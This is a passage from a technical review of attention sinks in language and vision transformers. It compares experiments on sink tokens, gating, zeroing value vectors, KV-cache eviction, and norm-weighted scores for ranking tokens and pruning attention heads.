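Zhang and colleagues gave diffusion language models a better sink by adding a token that attends only to itself but is visible to every other token. It can therefore absorb attention without collecting content from the text. They compared this model with an ordinary diffusion model and one with gated attention. The table gives each model's average score on eight benchmarks covering reading, common sense and mathematics.

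| Model | Training tokens | Ordinary | Sink token | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, starting from Qwen2.5 | 30 billion | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5B, starting from Qwen2.5 | 100 billion | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5B, from scratch | 100 billion | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

In the models that started from Qwen2.5, the new token received a large share of attention in the middle layers, and its value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. Nothing in the design required this, so training evidently gives short value vectors to a token that serves only as a sink.

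Zhang and colleagues then trained a version in which the sink's value vector was exactly zero in every layer. On the five benchmarks reported for this comparison, this version averaged 46.9, against 46.8 with a learned vector and 38.7 without a sink token. The benefit of the sink token therefore doesn't depend on anything stored in its value vector. Using two or four sink tokens instead of one didn't improve results further, and placing the token at the end of the text worked about as well as placing it at the beginning.

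Qwen2.5 is a text-generating model, so its heads had probably already learned to use the first token as a sink. The new token may partly restore an arrangement that the switch to diffusion disrupted. This can't explain the 5.5-point gain in the model trained from scratch. The heads' earlier training might help explain why gating, which was new to them, harmed the 1.5B model, though Zhang and colleagues attribute that to instability from the added parameters.

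### Gating in a vision model

Fesser and colleagues got a different result when they added gates to the vision transformer described earlier. The gates removed the few sinks with short vectors, but the number of sinks with vectors at least half the ordinary length rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. They conclude that giving a model an explicit way to suppress output pushes shared computation towards broadcast sinks.

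They also tried a separate pathway for shared information, which combines all the tokens into one vector and adds a scaled copy of it to each token. In the toy broadcast task, the pathway alone didn't stop the model from broadcasting through attention, so they added a training penalty on the part of the attention output that all tokens share. The table shows the effect in the vision model.

| Model | Sinks with short vectors | Sinks with vectors at least half the usual length | ImageNet accuracy |
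|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

The increase under gating is large, and it also appears under a stricter definition of a sink, where the count rises from 0.02 to 1.56. But each row comes from a single training run, and the two models that have the pathway began training with different settings for the strength of their layers' outputs. The fall in short-vector sinks from 0.25 to 0 is weaker evidence, because under the stricter definition the baseline has almost none either.

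The classification is also doubtful in a gated model, because it depends on the length of the sink's value vector and the gate acts afterwards. A head could attend to a token with a value vector of ordinary length and then multiply the result by nearly zero. The count would include that token as a broadcast sink even though the head adds almost nothing. A gate that can suppress the output also reduces the pressure during training to shorten the sink's value vector.

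Gating therefore doesn't always remove sinks, which limits how far the no-op account extends beyond language models. Showing that the new sinks broadcast would require measuring what the heads add after the gate.

### Sinks as a limit on mixing

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks help language models avoid over-mixing. Over many layers, the mixtures that attention adds can make the tokens' running vectors so similar that the model loses information about individual tokens. A sink slows this by taking attention weight away from the other tokens.

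Both accounts rely on the same gating effect but explain its purpose differently. Under the no-op account, a head attends to the sink because it has nothing useful to add to a particular token, so its attention to the sink should depend on whether its function applies to that token. Over-mixing is a property of the whole network, and it could make sinks useful even when each head has something relevant to add. If sinks serve to limit over-mixing, deeper models and longer texts should need stronger sinks.

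The toy models partly separate the no-op and over-mixing accounts. The models of Guo and colleagues and of Fesser and colleagues develop no-op sinks with only one layer, where repeated mixing can't occur. A sink with a short vector can therefore form without over-mixing, although over-mixing may strengthen sinks in large models. The results with sigmoid attention, gates and dedicated sink tokens don't distinguish the accounts, because each change lets a head reduce both unwanted updates and mixing. Zhang and colleagues interpret their zero-vector result as evidence about mixing, but the no-op account predicts it equally well.

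Over-mixing also gives a weaker reason for the sink's vector to be short than a no-op does, since a no-op requires a strong sink to have a short vector. Fesser and colleagues prove that adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. A sink with a long, constant vector could therefore limit mixing too, at least until layer normalisation rescales the tokens and shrinks those differences.

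## What happens when sink tokens are altered in trained models

If heads attend to a sink only to do nothing, setting its value vector to zero should barely change a trained model's predictions. Deleting the token should make them much worse, because its attention weight would then move to other tokens. Deletion badly harms most models tested, but setting the vector to zero is harmless only in some experiments.

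### Removing the first tokens

A text-generating model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the text. Its size can be limited by keeping only the most recent tokens, but Xiao and colleagues found that this stops working once the first token is removed from the cache.

Researchers ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Its perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the 1,024 most recent tokens, but 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones. For most of the book, the first four tokens were thousands of words away, so their meaning can hardly have helped. Replacing them with line breaks raised the perplexity only to 5.60, which confirms that their position matters far more than their content.

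The table shows perplexities for four other models on 400,000 tokens of books. The total cache size was the same in each row.

| Model | No first tokens | First token | First two | First four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

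Every model tested got worse without its first tokens. Perplexity rose about 350-fold in Llama-2-7B but only about 50% in Falcon-7B.

Dropping the sink token from the cache has the same effect as masking it. Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse in the model's performance to the change in the other tokens' attention weights. Putting line breaks first prevents the collapse because they become sinks themselves in that position.

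These experiments remove the sink's weight and its vector together, so they can't show which one the model needs. Another experiment in the same paper nearly separates the two. It involved training three models with 160 million parameters. One was ordinary, one had an extra token with learned content at the start of every text, and one had an extra token whose key and value vectors were both zero.

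| Model | No first tokens | First token | First two | First four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Extra token, learned | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Extra token, all zeros | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |

The learned token evidently counts as the first token in its row. If the zero token is counted the same way, removing it raised perplexity from 19.90 to 29,214. Its value vector is exactly zero, so it had added nothing to any head's output, and the increase must have come from the attention weight that moved to other tokens.

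The zero token was not quite sufficient on its own, since adding the next three tokens lowered perplexity from 19.90 to 18.01. This is likely because its key is zero, so its score is 0 whichever token the head is updating. To make almost no update, the head must push every other score well below zero. With a learned key, it can raise the sink's score instead.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reduced attention to the sink token without deleting the token, in two models that process video, audio and text. Setting the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero removed most of the attention to it. On one set of questions about videos, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7% to 37.8% in SALMONN2+. Setting the ten largest coordinates to zero lowered accuracy further, to 45.5% and 25.9%.

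The paper concludes that the sink's key carries meaningful information. But a key affects the output only through the attention weights, so the same losses would occur if the sink only kept weight away from other tokens.

### Shrinking the vector in language models

Cunningham and Cirone instead multiplied the first token's value vector in LLaMA-3.1-8B by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30, where that token acts as a sink. Perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each rose steadily as the factor fell towards zero, and they concluded that the first token is more than a passive placeholder. They report the results only as a curve, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

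The first token attends only to itself, so shrinking its value vector also changes what the heads add to its own running vector, unless the researchers exempted that update. This may in turn change its keys in later layers. The effect is probably small, because the first token's running vector is very long and the missing updates are short. Most of the rise in perplexity therefore probably comes from the other tokens, which no longer receive the sink's vector.

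In the same paper, Cunningham and Cirone also compared measures of token importance by ranking tokens on each measure and setting the value vectors of the highest-ranked ones to zero in every layer. They normally protected sinks, which they identified by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the beginning-of-text token. Without this protection, zeroing the value vectors of the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their signed contribution caused a smoother decline, because this measure ranks sinks lower.

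This test covered LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Qwen3-8B also deteriorated early when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked tokens. It has several sinks, and most of the measures, including those that account for vector length, rank some of them as unimportant. A token can therefore have a low norm-weighted score even if the model needs it.

The collapse is hard to explain if the sink is a pure no-op, because the procedure changes only value vectors and the sink can still absorb attention. However, the procedure also zeroes the value vectors of other heavily attended tokens, so it isolates the sink's effect less well than the scaling experiment does.

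### Suppression by opposition

Cunningham and Cirone attribute these results to the direction of the sink's vector, which in LLaMA-3.1-8B points partly away from the common direction of the other tokens' vectors. In their account, the sink cancels part of the combined contribution of many small attention weights, so it suppresses other tokens as well as taking weight from them.

A hypothetical example, not taken from the paper, shows the effect using the vectors from the earlier worked example. The sink's vector is (−0.4, −0.3), and the head's average of the other tokens is (3, 2.75). The last column shows the length of the output if the sink's vector were zero.

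| Weight on the sink | Output | Length | Length with a zero sink vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (3.00, 2.75) | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| 50% | (1.30, 1.23) | 1.79 | 2.03 |
| 80% | (0.28, 0.31) | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 89% | (−0.03, 0.04) | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 95% | (−0.23, −0.15) | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 100% | (−0.40, −0.30) | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The output is shortest when the sink has 89% of the weight, because the sink's term then cancels nearly everything the other tokens contribute. As the sink's weight increases further, its vector starts to dominate, and the output's length rises to 0.50.

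Setting the sink's vector to zero at a weight of 89% would make the output ten times as long. To shorten the output to 0.04, a sink with a zero vector would need a weight of 98.9%, which requires a score about 2.4 higher. Opposition therefore lets a head bring its output close to zero with less extreme scores.

The example exaggerates the effect because its two vectors have a cosine of −0.995, while the published cosines for LLaMA-3.1-8B imply a value of roughly −0.45. With a cosine of −0.45 and the same vector lengths, the output would be shortest at a weight of 94%, where its length would be 0.42. That result is much closer to the ordinary no-op account.

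Cunningham and Cirone also plotted head outputs relative to the common direction. They drew a cone around that direction that contained 90% of the other tokens' vectors. With the sink's vector present, the shortest outputs lay outside the cone, but with the vector set to zero, they all fell inside it. The researchers take this as evidence that the sink prevents weak attention from adding noise along the common direction.

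However, much of this follows from arithmetic. Without the sink's term, a head's output is a positively weighted sum of ordinary vectors, and such a sum usually points the same way as the vectors in it. The plot shows that the sink changes the direction of short outputs, but not that later layers depend on the change.

The scaling experiment can't establish this either, because it shrinks the whole vector. Cunningham and Cirone divide the vector into a part that opposes the common direction and a part at right angles to it. Removing only the opposing part would be a more direct test. If suppression by opposition explains the rise in perplexity, removing that part should raise perplexity nearly as much as removing the whole vector.

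### Altering sinks in vision models

Fesser and colleagues found less dependence on short sink vectors in pretrained vision transformers. They altered sinks and measured how far the final vectors of the image patches moved. When a sink's vector was very short, setting it to zero or replacing it with the head's average sink vector or the sink vector from another image changed little. Inserting an ordinary token's vector, or masking the sink so that its attention moved to other tokens, had a much larger effect. The no-op account predicts this pattern.

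Broadcast sinks, by contrast, have vectors of ordinary length, and setting those vectors to zero or masking the sinks changed the patches substantially. But replacing a sink's vector with the head's average sink vector, or with a sink vector from another image, had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's vector. These sinks evidently add a sizeable vector that is nearly the same for every image, so in the tested heads they work more like a fixed bias than a way to carry information about the image.

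The paper plots the results for pretrained models without giving numbers, but it reports exact errors for its small suppression and broadcast models. The table shows the mean squared error after each change.

| Change to the sink | Suppression task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Vector set to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
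| Sink vector from another sequence | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Ordinary vector from another sequence | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Sink masked | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

In the suppression model, giving the sink an ordinary vector does more harm than masking it. With an ordinary vector at the sink, the tokens that need a no-op take about 99% of their update from that vector. Masking spreads the weight over other tokens, whose vectors probably partly cancel.

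In the first layer of the broadcast model, setting the sink's vector to zero multiplied the error by about 90, whereas replacing it with a sink vector from an unrelated sequence only doubled the error. The vector's particular content therefore matters little in that layer, although the model fails without a typical sink vector. Zeroing removes whatever all sink vectors have in common and gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so a large error after zeroing doesn't by itself show that the vector's particular content matters.

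The rise in perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B may have the same cause. The rise shows that the model depends on its first token's vector, but that vector may carry no information about the text.

### Sinks as constant biases

A sink can matter without carrying information if later layers rely on a fixed vector from it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* credits this idea to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) by Sun, Chen and colleagues, which treated sinks as implicit biases. Nearly all tokens attend strongly to the same sink, so its vector contributes to nearly every token's update.

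The bias is not quite constant, because tokens give the sink different weights. If ᾱ is the average weight, the sink's term for token i splits into two parts:

αᵢₛf(xₛ) = ᾱf(xₛ) + (αᵢₛ − ᾱ)f(xₛ)

The first part, the sink vector times its average weight, is the same for every token, so an ordinary output bias could replace it. The second part lies along the same line but varies in size with the weight each token gives the sink. For example, if the sink vector has length 0.5 and its average weight is 0.7, the constant part has length 0.35. A token that gives the sink a weight of 0.9 receives 0.10 more than this, and one that gives it 0.5 receives 0.10 less.

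In text-generating models, the sink's vector also barely changes from one input to the next. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, compared the first token's running vector across inputs in two models that combine images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and found it nearly identical each time. This is expected, since the first token can attend only to itself. Only the amount of this fixed vector that each token receives varies.

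The omni-modal study looked for evidence that this bias is useful by removing individual heads from Qwen2.5-Omni and measuring accuracy on two parts of a benchmark. Removing one head that gave 75.5% of its attention to the sink raised the two accuracies by a combined 1.36 percentage points, while removing another that gave it 77.6% lowered them by a combined 3.91 points. The researchers infer from differences like these that sink vectors carry functional information.

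However, removing a head also removes everything it takes from other tokens. A head that attends mostly to the sink can still be essential on the few occasions when it attends to other tokens. Guo and colleagues documented such a head in Llama-2-7B, which is active on program code but dormant on Wikipedia text. Two heads with the same average attention to the sink can therefore differ greatly in importance, even if neither head's sink vector matters.

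In another experiment, the omni-modal study rotated the head outputs of other tokens towards the sink's value vector without changing their lengths. Accuracy on three tasks rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and those tokens then attended less to the sink. The paper suggests that the rotation gave them the bias they would otherwise receive by attending to the sink. This is consistent with later layers using the sink's direction, but the gains are small. Rotating the outputs towards an arbitrary direction would help show whether the sink's direction is special.

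### Turning the first token into a summary

Zhu and colleagues changed one chosen layer so that, while the model reads the prompt, the first token can attend to the whole prompt. Normally it can't attend to any later tokens. All other tokens keep their usual restrictions. In later layers, the first token's key and value vectors depend on the prompt, and tokens that attend to it can use that information.

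One test of whether the token had become specific to its prompt was to match its running vector to the right prompt out of 500. At the best layer, this succeeded for 68% of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

They then compared models with and without the change, giving both the same instruction to reason step by step. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 60.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. It rose by 1.2 to 2.8 points in the other five comparisons, which covered Qwen and Gemma models.

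These results show that trained models can tolerate, and even benefit from, a changed sink vector. Llama-3.1-8B is the model in which shrinking the vector raised perplexity, so the kind of change evidently matters. The model can use what a prompt-dependent vector adds, while setting the vector to zero only removes what was there. The results don't show that an ordinary first token summarises the text, since the token became a summary only because the researchers changed the rules of attention.

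The change also reduced attention to the first token, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The large drop in Qwen3-VL-8B did not cause anything like the collapse that Xiao and colleagues observed, so a sink's attention can move elsewhere without ruining a model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, nearly all of it moved to the question and instructions.

However, Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, based on accuracy on a held-out tenth of the questions, which filters out layers where the same change lowers accuracy. The omni-modal study also let sinks attend to the rest of the input, but over a wide range of layers instead of one, and accuracy rose by no more than 0.25 points.

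### Tagging tokens for later layers

A sink could also help later layers tell tokens apart. The title of *Attention Sinks: A 'Catch, Tag, Release' Mechanism for Embeddings* (2025), by Stephen Zhang and two co-authors, suggests such a role. In principle, a sink can tag tokens even if its vector never changes, because tokens differ in how much of that vector they receive.

Suppose a sink has a vector of length 0.5. One token gives it a weight of 0.9, and another gives it 0.2. The first token then receives 0.45 along the sink's direction, and the second receives 0.10. A later head could use this difference to attend to one token and ignore the other. A smaller contribution from the sink would indicate that the earlier head had responded more strongly to that token, since a head gives the sink less weight when it finds a good match.

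A tag depends on the varying part of the sink's term, because the constant part reaches all tokens equally and can't distinguish between them. When Fesser and colleagues substituted a head's average sink vector in the vision experiments, the attention weights stayed the same, so any tag would have survived nearly unchanged. The small effect of that substitution therefore doesn't count against tagging. Zeroing would erase a tag, but zeroing the sinks with short vectors did little harm, so those sinks probably don't hold important tags in the tested models.

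### Why zeroing harms some models and not others

Zeroing the sink's vector raised perplexity in LLaMA-3.1-8B, while zeroing the short sink vectors in vision transformers had little effect. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in more than model type.

Fesser and colleagues sorted sinks by vector length before altering them, so their no-op group contained only sinks with very short vectors. Cunningham and Cirone altered the first token in every head of 29 layers, regardless of its vector's length. Any heads where that vector is longer would not belong to the no-op group in a vision model, and zeroing the longer vectors could have caused part of the harm.

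The number of altered heads also matters. The experiment covered 928 heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 32 in each of 29 layers. If each head added a sink term of length 0.1 to a token, the sum would have a length of about 3 if the terms' directions were unrelated, and about 93 if they were all the same. Terms that are negligible individually can therefore add up to a substantial part of the residual stream. In LLaMA-8B, the first token supplies about 14% of a layer's attention output on average, and the experiment removed this contribution in nearly every layer. Vision transformers have strong sinks in far fewer heads, so zeroing all of those sinks at once would remove less.

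Small changes can also compound across layers, because each layer receives inputs slightly different from those in training and its own output then departs further from normal. Zeroing the vector in one layer at a time, then in growing groups of layers, would show whether the damage grows faster than the number of layers altered.

In a vision transformer, a sink's vector can vary from image to image, so replacing it with its average removes the variation and keeps the constant part. In a language model that always starts with the same token, the vector already equals its average, so the replacement changes nothing. Zeroing the vector is then the obvious test, but it removes the constant part along with any suppression or tagging.

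One could test whether the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B serves only as a constant bias by setting its vector to zero and adding its average term, ᾱf(xₛ), to each head's output. If perplexity returned to normal, the constant would be sufficient. If perplexity stayed high, the varying part of the term would matter, and suppression and tagging would both remain possible explanations.

The outcome measures differ as well. Perplexity reflects every prediction in a text, so a small shift that affects all tokens can change it. The movement of patch vectors does not measure performance, and neither paper gives figures for its pretrained models that would allow a comparison.

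Models seem to acquire their dependence on a particular sink vector in training. Zhang and colleagues' diffusion language models performed equally well with a learned sink vector and with one fixed at zero throughout training. Xiao and colleagues' model with a zero token also matched the ordinary model once the cache held its first four tokens. Attention therefore doesn't need a nonzero vector at the sink to work well, but a model trained with one may adapt its later layers to it. This adaptation, together with the large number of heads that the experiment altered, could explain the LLaMA result without the sink having any other special function.

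## Norm-weighted scores put to use in ranking tokens and heads

If norm-weighted attention measures contribution better than attention weights do, it should be better at finding tokens and heads that a model doesn't need. Researchers have tested this by ranking tokens or heads on several measures, removing some of the tokens or heads, and recording how much worse the model's predictions become.

### Removing the most and least important tokens

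In the removal test mentioned earlier, Cunningham and Cirone compared four measures in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- the attention weight
- norm-weighted attention
- norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output
- the absolute value of the signed contribution to the layer's output, which also takes direction into account

A token's score in a head is the average of the norm-weighted measure over every position that can attend to the token. In each layer, the transformed vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens are set to zero, without redistributing their attention weight to other tokens.

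Each measure was judged by two results. Comprehensiveness is the average change in perplexity after removing the highest-scoring tokens, which should be a large rise if the measure is good. Sufficiency is the average change after removing the lowest-scoring tokens, which should be small.

On school mathematics problems, the attention weight did worst on both and the signed contribution did best, in all four models and at every removal rate. Norm-weighting improved on the attention weight, dividing by the output's length added little, and including direction brought the largest gain. The results appear only as curves, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences. The order was much the same on web text. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, ranking by signed contribution also let more low-scoring tokens be removed before accuracy fell on multiple-choice and reading tasks.

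Direction probably matters so much because the test removes many tokens at once. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average cosine between a token's transformed vector and the layer's output is only about 0.01, so a typical vector is nearly at right angles to the output. Suppose the test removes 100 terms of length 1, which get the same norm-weighted scores whatever their directions. Their sum has a length of about 10 if their directions are unrelated, but if each has a component of 0.3 along the output, those components alone add up to 30.

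Dividing by the output's length only gives tokens with short outputs more influence in the average. It can't change how the heads in a layer compare for a given token, because they all share the same output for that token. Cunningham and Cirone nevertheless attribute the small gain from the division to differences in how much each head influences the layer.

The main test protects sinks from removal. This hides the largest error of ranking by attention weight, which is that it places sinks far too high as contributors. It also leaves only tokens whose vectors have fairly similar lengths, which may be why adding length to the score helps less than adding direction.

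Protection also affects how to interpret comprehensiveness. Without it, perplexity rises very sharply, as described earlier, which by the definition of comprehensiveness counts in favour of the attention weight. Cunningham and Cirone instead count this rise against the attention weight, because they consider sinks meaningless. Their main test therefore shows which measure best ranks tokens with content, rather than which vectors a model depends on.

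### Choosing which tokens to keep in the cache

Token rankings can be used to limit the size of a language model's cache of key and value vectors. H2O deletes the tokens that have received the least total attention. Scissorhands, a similar method, counts only recent attention. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied both methods' scores by the length of the token's value vector, measured before the output matrix as the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. This requires storing one extra number for every 256 in the cache and had almost no effect on speed.

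They tested the change on LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k, using 16 tasks, including answering questions about long documents, summarising them and completing code. The cache could hold half of the prompt. The table shows plain averages over the 16 tasks, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Full cache | H2O | H2O with length | Scissorhands | Scissorhands with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
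| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 32.7 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

The versions that used vector length did better on 12 to 14 of the 16 tasks in each comparison. On average, they recovered between about half and four-fifths of the score lost by using a smaller cache. These averages combine several kinds of score, so they are only a rough summary.

Selecting tokens by the new score would often delete the sinks, because in most heads in layers 3 to 31 of LLaMA2-7B-chat, two sinks near the start of the text have value vectors close to zero. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe therefore keep the first 20 tokens in LLaMA2 and the first 40 in Vicuna, whatever their scores.

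The original H2O and Scissorhands have no such rule, so the comparison changes two things. Both methods would probably keep the sinks anyway, because sinks receive so much attention, but they might delete other early tokens, which can include part of the instructions. Keeping only the first 20 tokens and the most recent ones gave LLaMA2 an average of 30.0, so the early tokens can't account for all of the improvement, though they could account for part of it. Testing the original scores with the same protected tokens would show how much of the gain comes from vector length.

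The sinks need special treatment because deleting a token from the cache masks it. *DropKV* (2026) calculates the effect of deletion with the masking formula given earlier, α/(1 − α) times the difference between the head's output and the token's vector. The table applies this formula to the worked example with [SEP], "bank" and "the".

| Token | Norm-weighted attention | Change in output if deleted |
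|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.40 | 3.65 |
| "bank" | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Norm-weighted attention is close to the true effect of deletion for "bank" and "the", as it is whenever a token has a small weight and a vector much longer than the head's output. For [SEP], it is about nine times too small. Weighting by vector length is thus a reasonable shortcut for most tokens, provided that the method protects the sinks. Protecting a fixed number of early tokens may not always be enough, because the second sink in LLaMA2 is often the first full stop or line break, which can come after the 20th token.

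Later cache methods use vector length in different ways. *SelKV* (2026) combines it with attention to decide which tokens to keep, and *DepthKV* (2026) defines versions of H2O with and without it. *AhaKV* (2025) squares the lengths and averages them over neighbouring tokens, on the grounds that using the raw lengths, which vary abruptly, would break up the remaining text.

Not every method benefits from weighting by the length of value vectors. *KVCompose* (2025) found that these lengths vary by a factor of up to about 100, but after trying scores with and without them, it used attention alone because that was simple and reliable. In a method that doesn't protect sinks, the harm from deleting them could cancel out the benefit of weighting by length elsewhere.

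Other methods estimate the effect of deletion directly. *CriticalKV* (2025) selects tokens to limit the change in each head's output. On 200 news-summarisation examples, this reduced the average change in 92% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 86% in Mistral-7B. *PeekKV* (2026) derives the exact change from deleting one token. The formula divides by 1 − α, so the software keeps that value from falling below one millionth.

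A smaller change in a head's output doesn't guarantee better predictions, since later layers may amplify some changes and be unaffected by others. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) therefore adds up the changes across heads and estimates their effect on the model's next-token probabilities.

### Finding inactive heads

If a head attends mainly to a sink with a short vector, its output vector should also be short, and removing the head should do little harm. One could find such heads by measuring their attention to the sink or the length of their output vectors. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares these and other approaches in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families.

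They used 12 scores, based on attention weights, value vectors or head outputs. For each input, they zeroed the outputs of the heads that a score classified as inactive, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Selecting heads separately for each input accounts for heads that are active on some texts and inactive on others.

Choosing heads by their average attention to the first token made it possible to remove 4.61% of them on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other scores for each model raised this to 12.18%. The average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer ranked first among the scores in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13.

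The 12.18% figure overstates the advantage because it comes from comparing one score with the best of eleven, chosen on the same test. A fairer comparison uses the relative output length for every model. The researchers reported this for three models, before and after applying the output matrix. The table shows the share of heads they could remove within the same 1% limit.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
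|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to first token | 1.01% | 5.67% | 1.25% |
| Output length before the matrix | 10.97% | 7.29% | 7.54% |
| Output length after the matrix | 9.88% | 5.95% | 9.04% |

Output length does better in all three models, though only slightly in Qwen2.5-3B when measured after the matrix. Neither measurement point is consistently better, so the arbitrary scale of value vectors doesn't seem to affect this test much.

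Attention to the first token is also a poor measure of attention to sinks in some models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues observed that Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and that OLMo-2 has an additional sink later in the text. To mark 15% of heads as inactive in an OLMo-2 model on MMLU, they had to include heads that gave the first token as little as 7.7% of their attention. The score's failure in OLMo-2 is therefore weak evidence about heads that attend strongly to sinks.

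But the location of the sink can't explain every case. Llama-3.1-8B does use its first token as a sink, and output length still identified 17.11% of its heads as removable, compared with 8.56% for attention to the first token. The two scores also select mostly different heads. When each selected about 10% of the heads in this model, fewer than one in five of the heads with short outputs were also among the heads that attended most to the first token.

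"Inactive" is a loose description of the removed heads. In the OLMo-2 model, marking 15% of heads as inactive on MMLU meant including any head whose output norm was below 46% of the layer's average, which isn't close to zero. MMLU accuracy depends only on which of four answers the model gives the highest probability, so it can stay the same while other predictions get worse.

Output length can also miss a head that does nothing in the other sense described earlier, where the head always adds the same long vector. The score is also limited as a way to save computation, because the model must calculate a head's output before deciding whether to discard it.

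### Removing heads by type

Mudarisov and colleagues sorted attention heads into three types by which token usually has the largest product of attention weight and value-vector length. They then tested whether these types help to decide which heads to remove. They kept the same number of heads in every layer and measured how much the model's loss on web text increased.

Their method ranked the three types by the average harm from removing a single head, then ranked the heads within each type by the harm each one caused. They estimated both on separate data. In LLaMA-2-7B, this method worked best when they kept most of the heads, but simpler rankings could do better when they removed many. In Mistral-7B, several simple rankings and random removal did as well or better at intermediate levels of removal.

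These results only weakly support using vector length to choose heads. The method uses a measure of how much harm each head causes on its own, which the simpler rankings don't. The comparison also lacks a ranking based on individual harm alone, so it can't show whether classifying heads into the three types adds anything.

In Gemma-7B, a single head can make averages misleading. Removing head 12 of the first layer raised the loss by 79.78, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by more than 10³⁴. Removing any other head raised the loss by at most 1.68. When the researchers kept a random 75% of the heads in each layer, the loss rose by about 113 to 233 if the selection excluded head 12, but mostly by 0.4 to 8.1 if it included that head.

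The critical head belongs to the type in which the largest product usually comes from neither the first token nor the token being updated. It accounts for most of that type's average harm, although the median harm is close to zero. Mudarisov and colleagues therefore kept this head in every later Gemma-7B comparison. A head's type doesn't show whether it is critical in this way, so a method that removes heads by type needs a separate check for such heads.

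They also examined whether attention weights predict the harm from removing a head. Heads that attended more to the first token were generally less harmful to remove, as the no-op hypothesis predicts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the rank correlation was −0.50 on one collection of web text but only −0.13 on Wikipedia. In Mistral-7B, it was −0.31 on the web text and −0.15 on Wikipedia. They didn't report the same correlations for norm-weighted attention, so we can't tell from these results whether including vector length would improve the prediction.

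### Reading weighted attention maps

Researchers can also use the same measures to display a head. Cunningham and Cirone plotted attention maps for two randomly selected heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B alongside maps of signed contributions. The first token appears as a strong vertical stripe in the attention maps but contributes very little in the contribution maps.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the ordinary attention maps and plotted the lengths of the value vectors and head outputs next to them. Unlike a weighted map, these plots show both where a head attends and whether its whole output is close to zero.

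A faint column for a sink in a norm-weighted map doesn't mean the model could do without that token, though it is easy to misread it that way. In the worked example, the map would show [SEP] contributing less than "bank", although deleting [SEP] would change the output more than four times as much as deleting "bank".

Maps of single heads also do not show any cancellation between heads. A map of signed contributions to the whole layer accounts for it, but its values depend on every head, so a cell for one head can change when only another head's output has changed.

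The column labels can be misleading too. A column labelled "bank" shows what a head takes from the vector at that position. After several layers, that vector may include information that earlier heads copied from other words, so a large contribution from it may come partly from those words.
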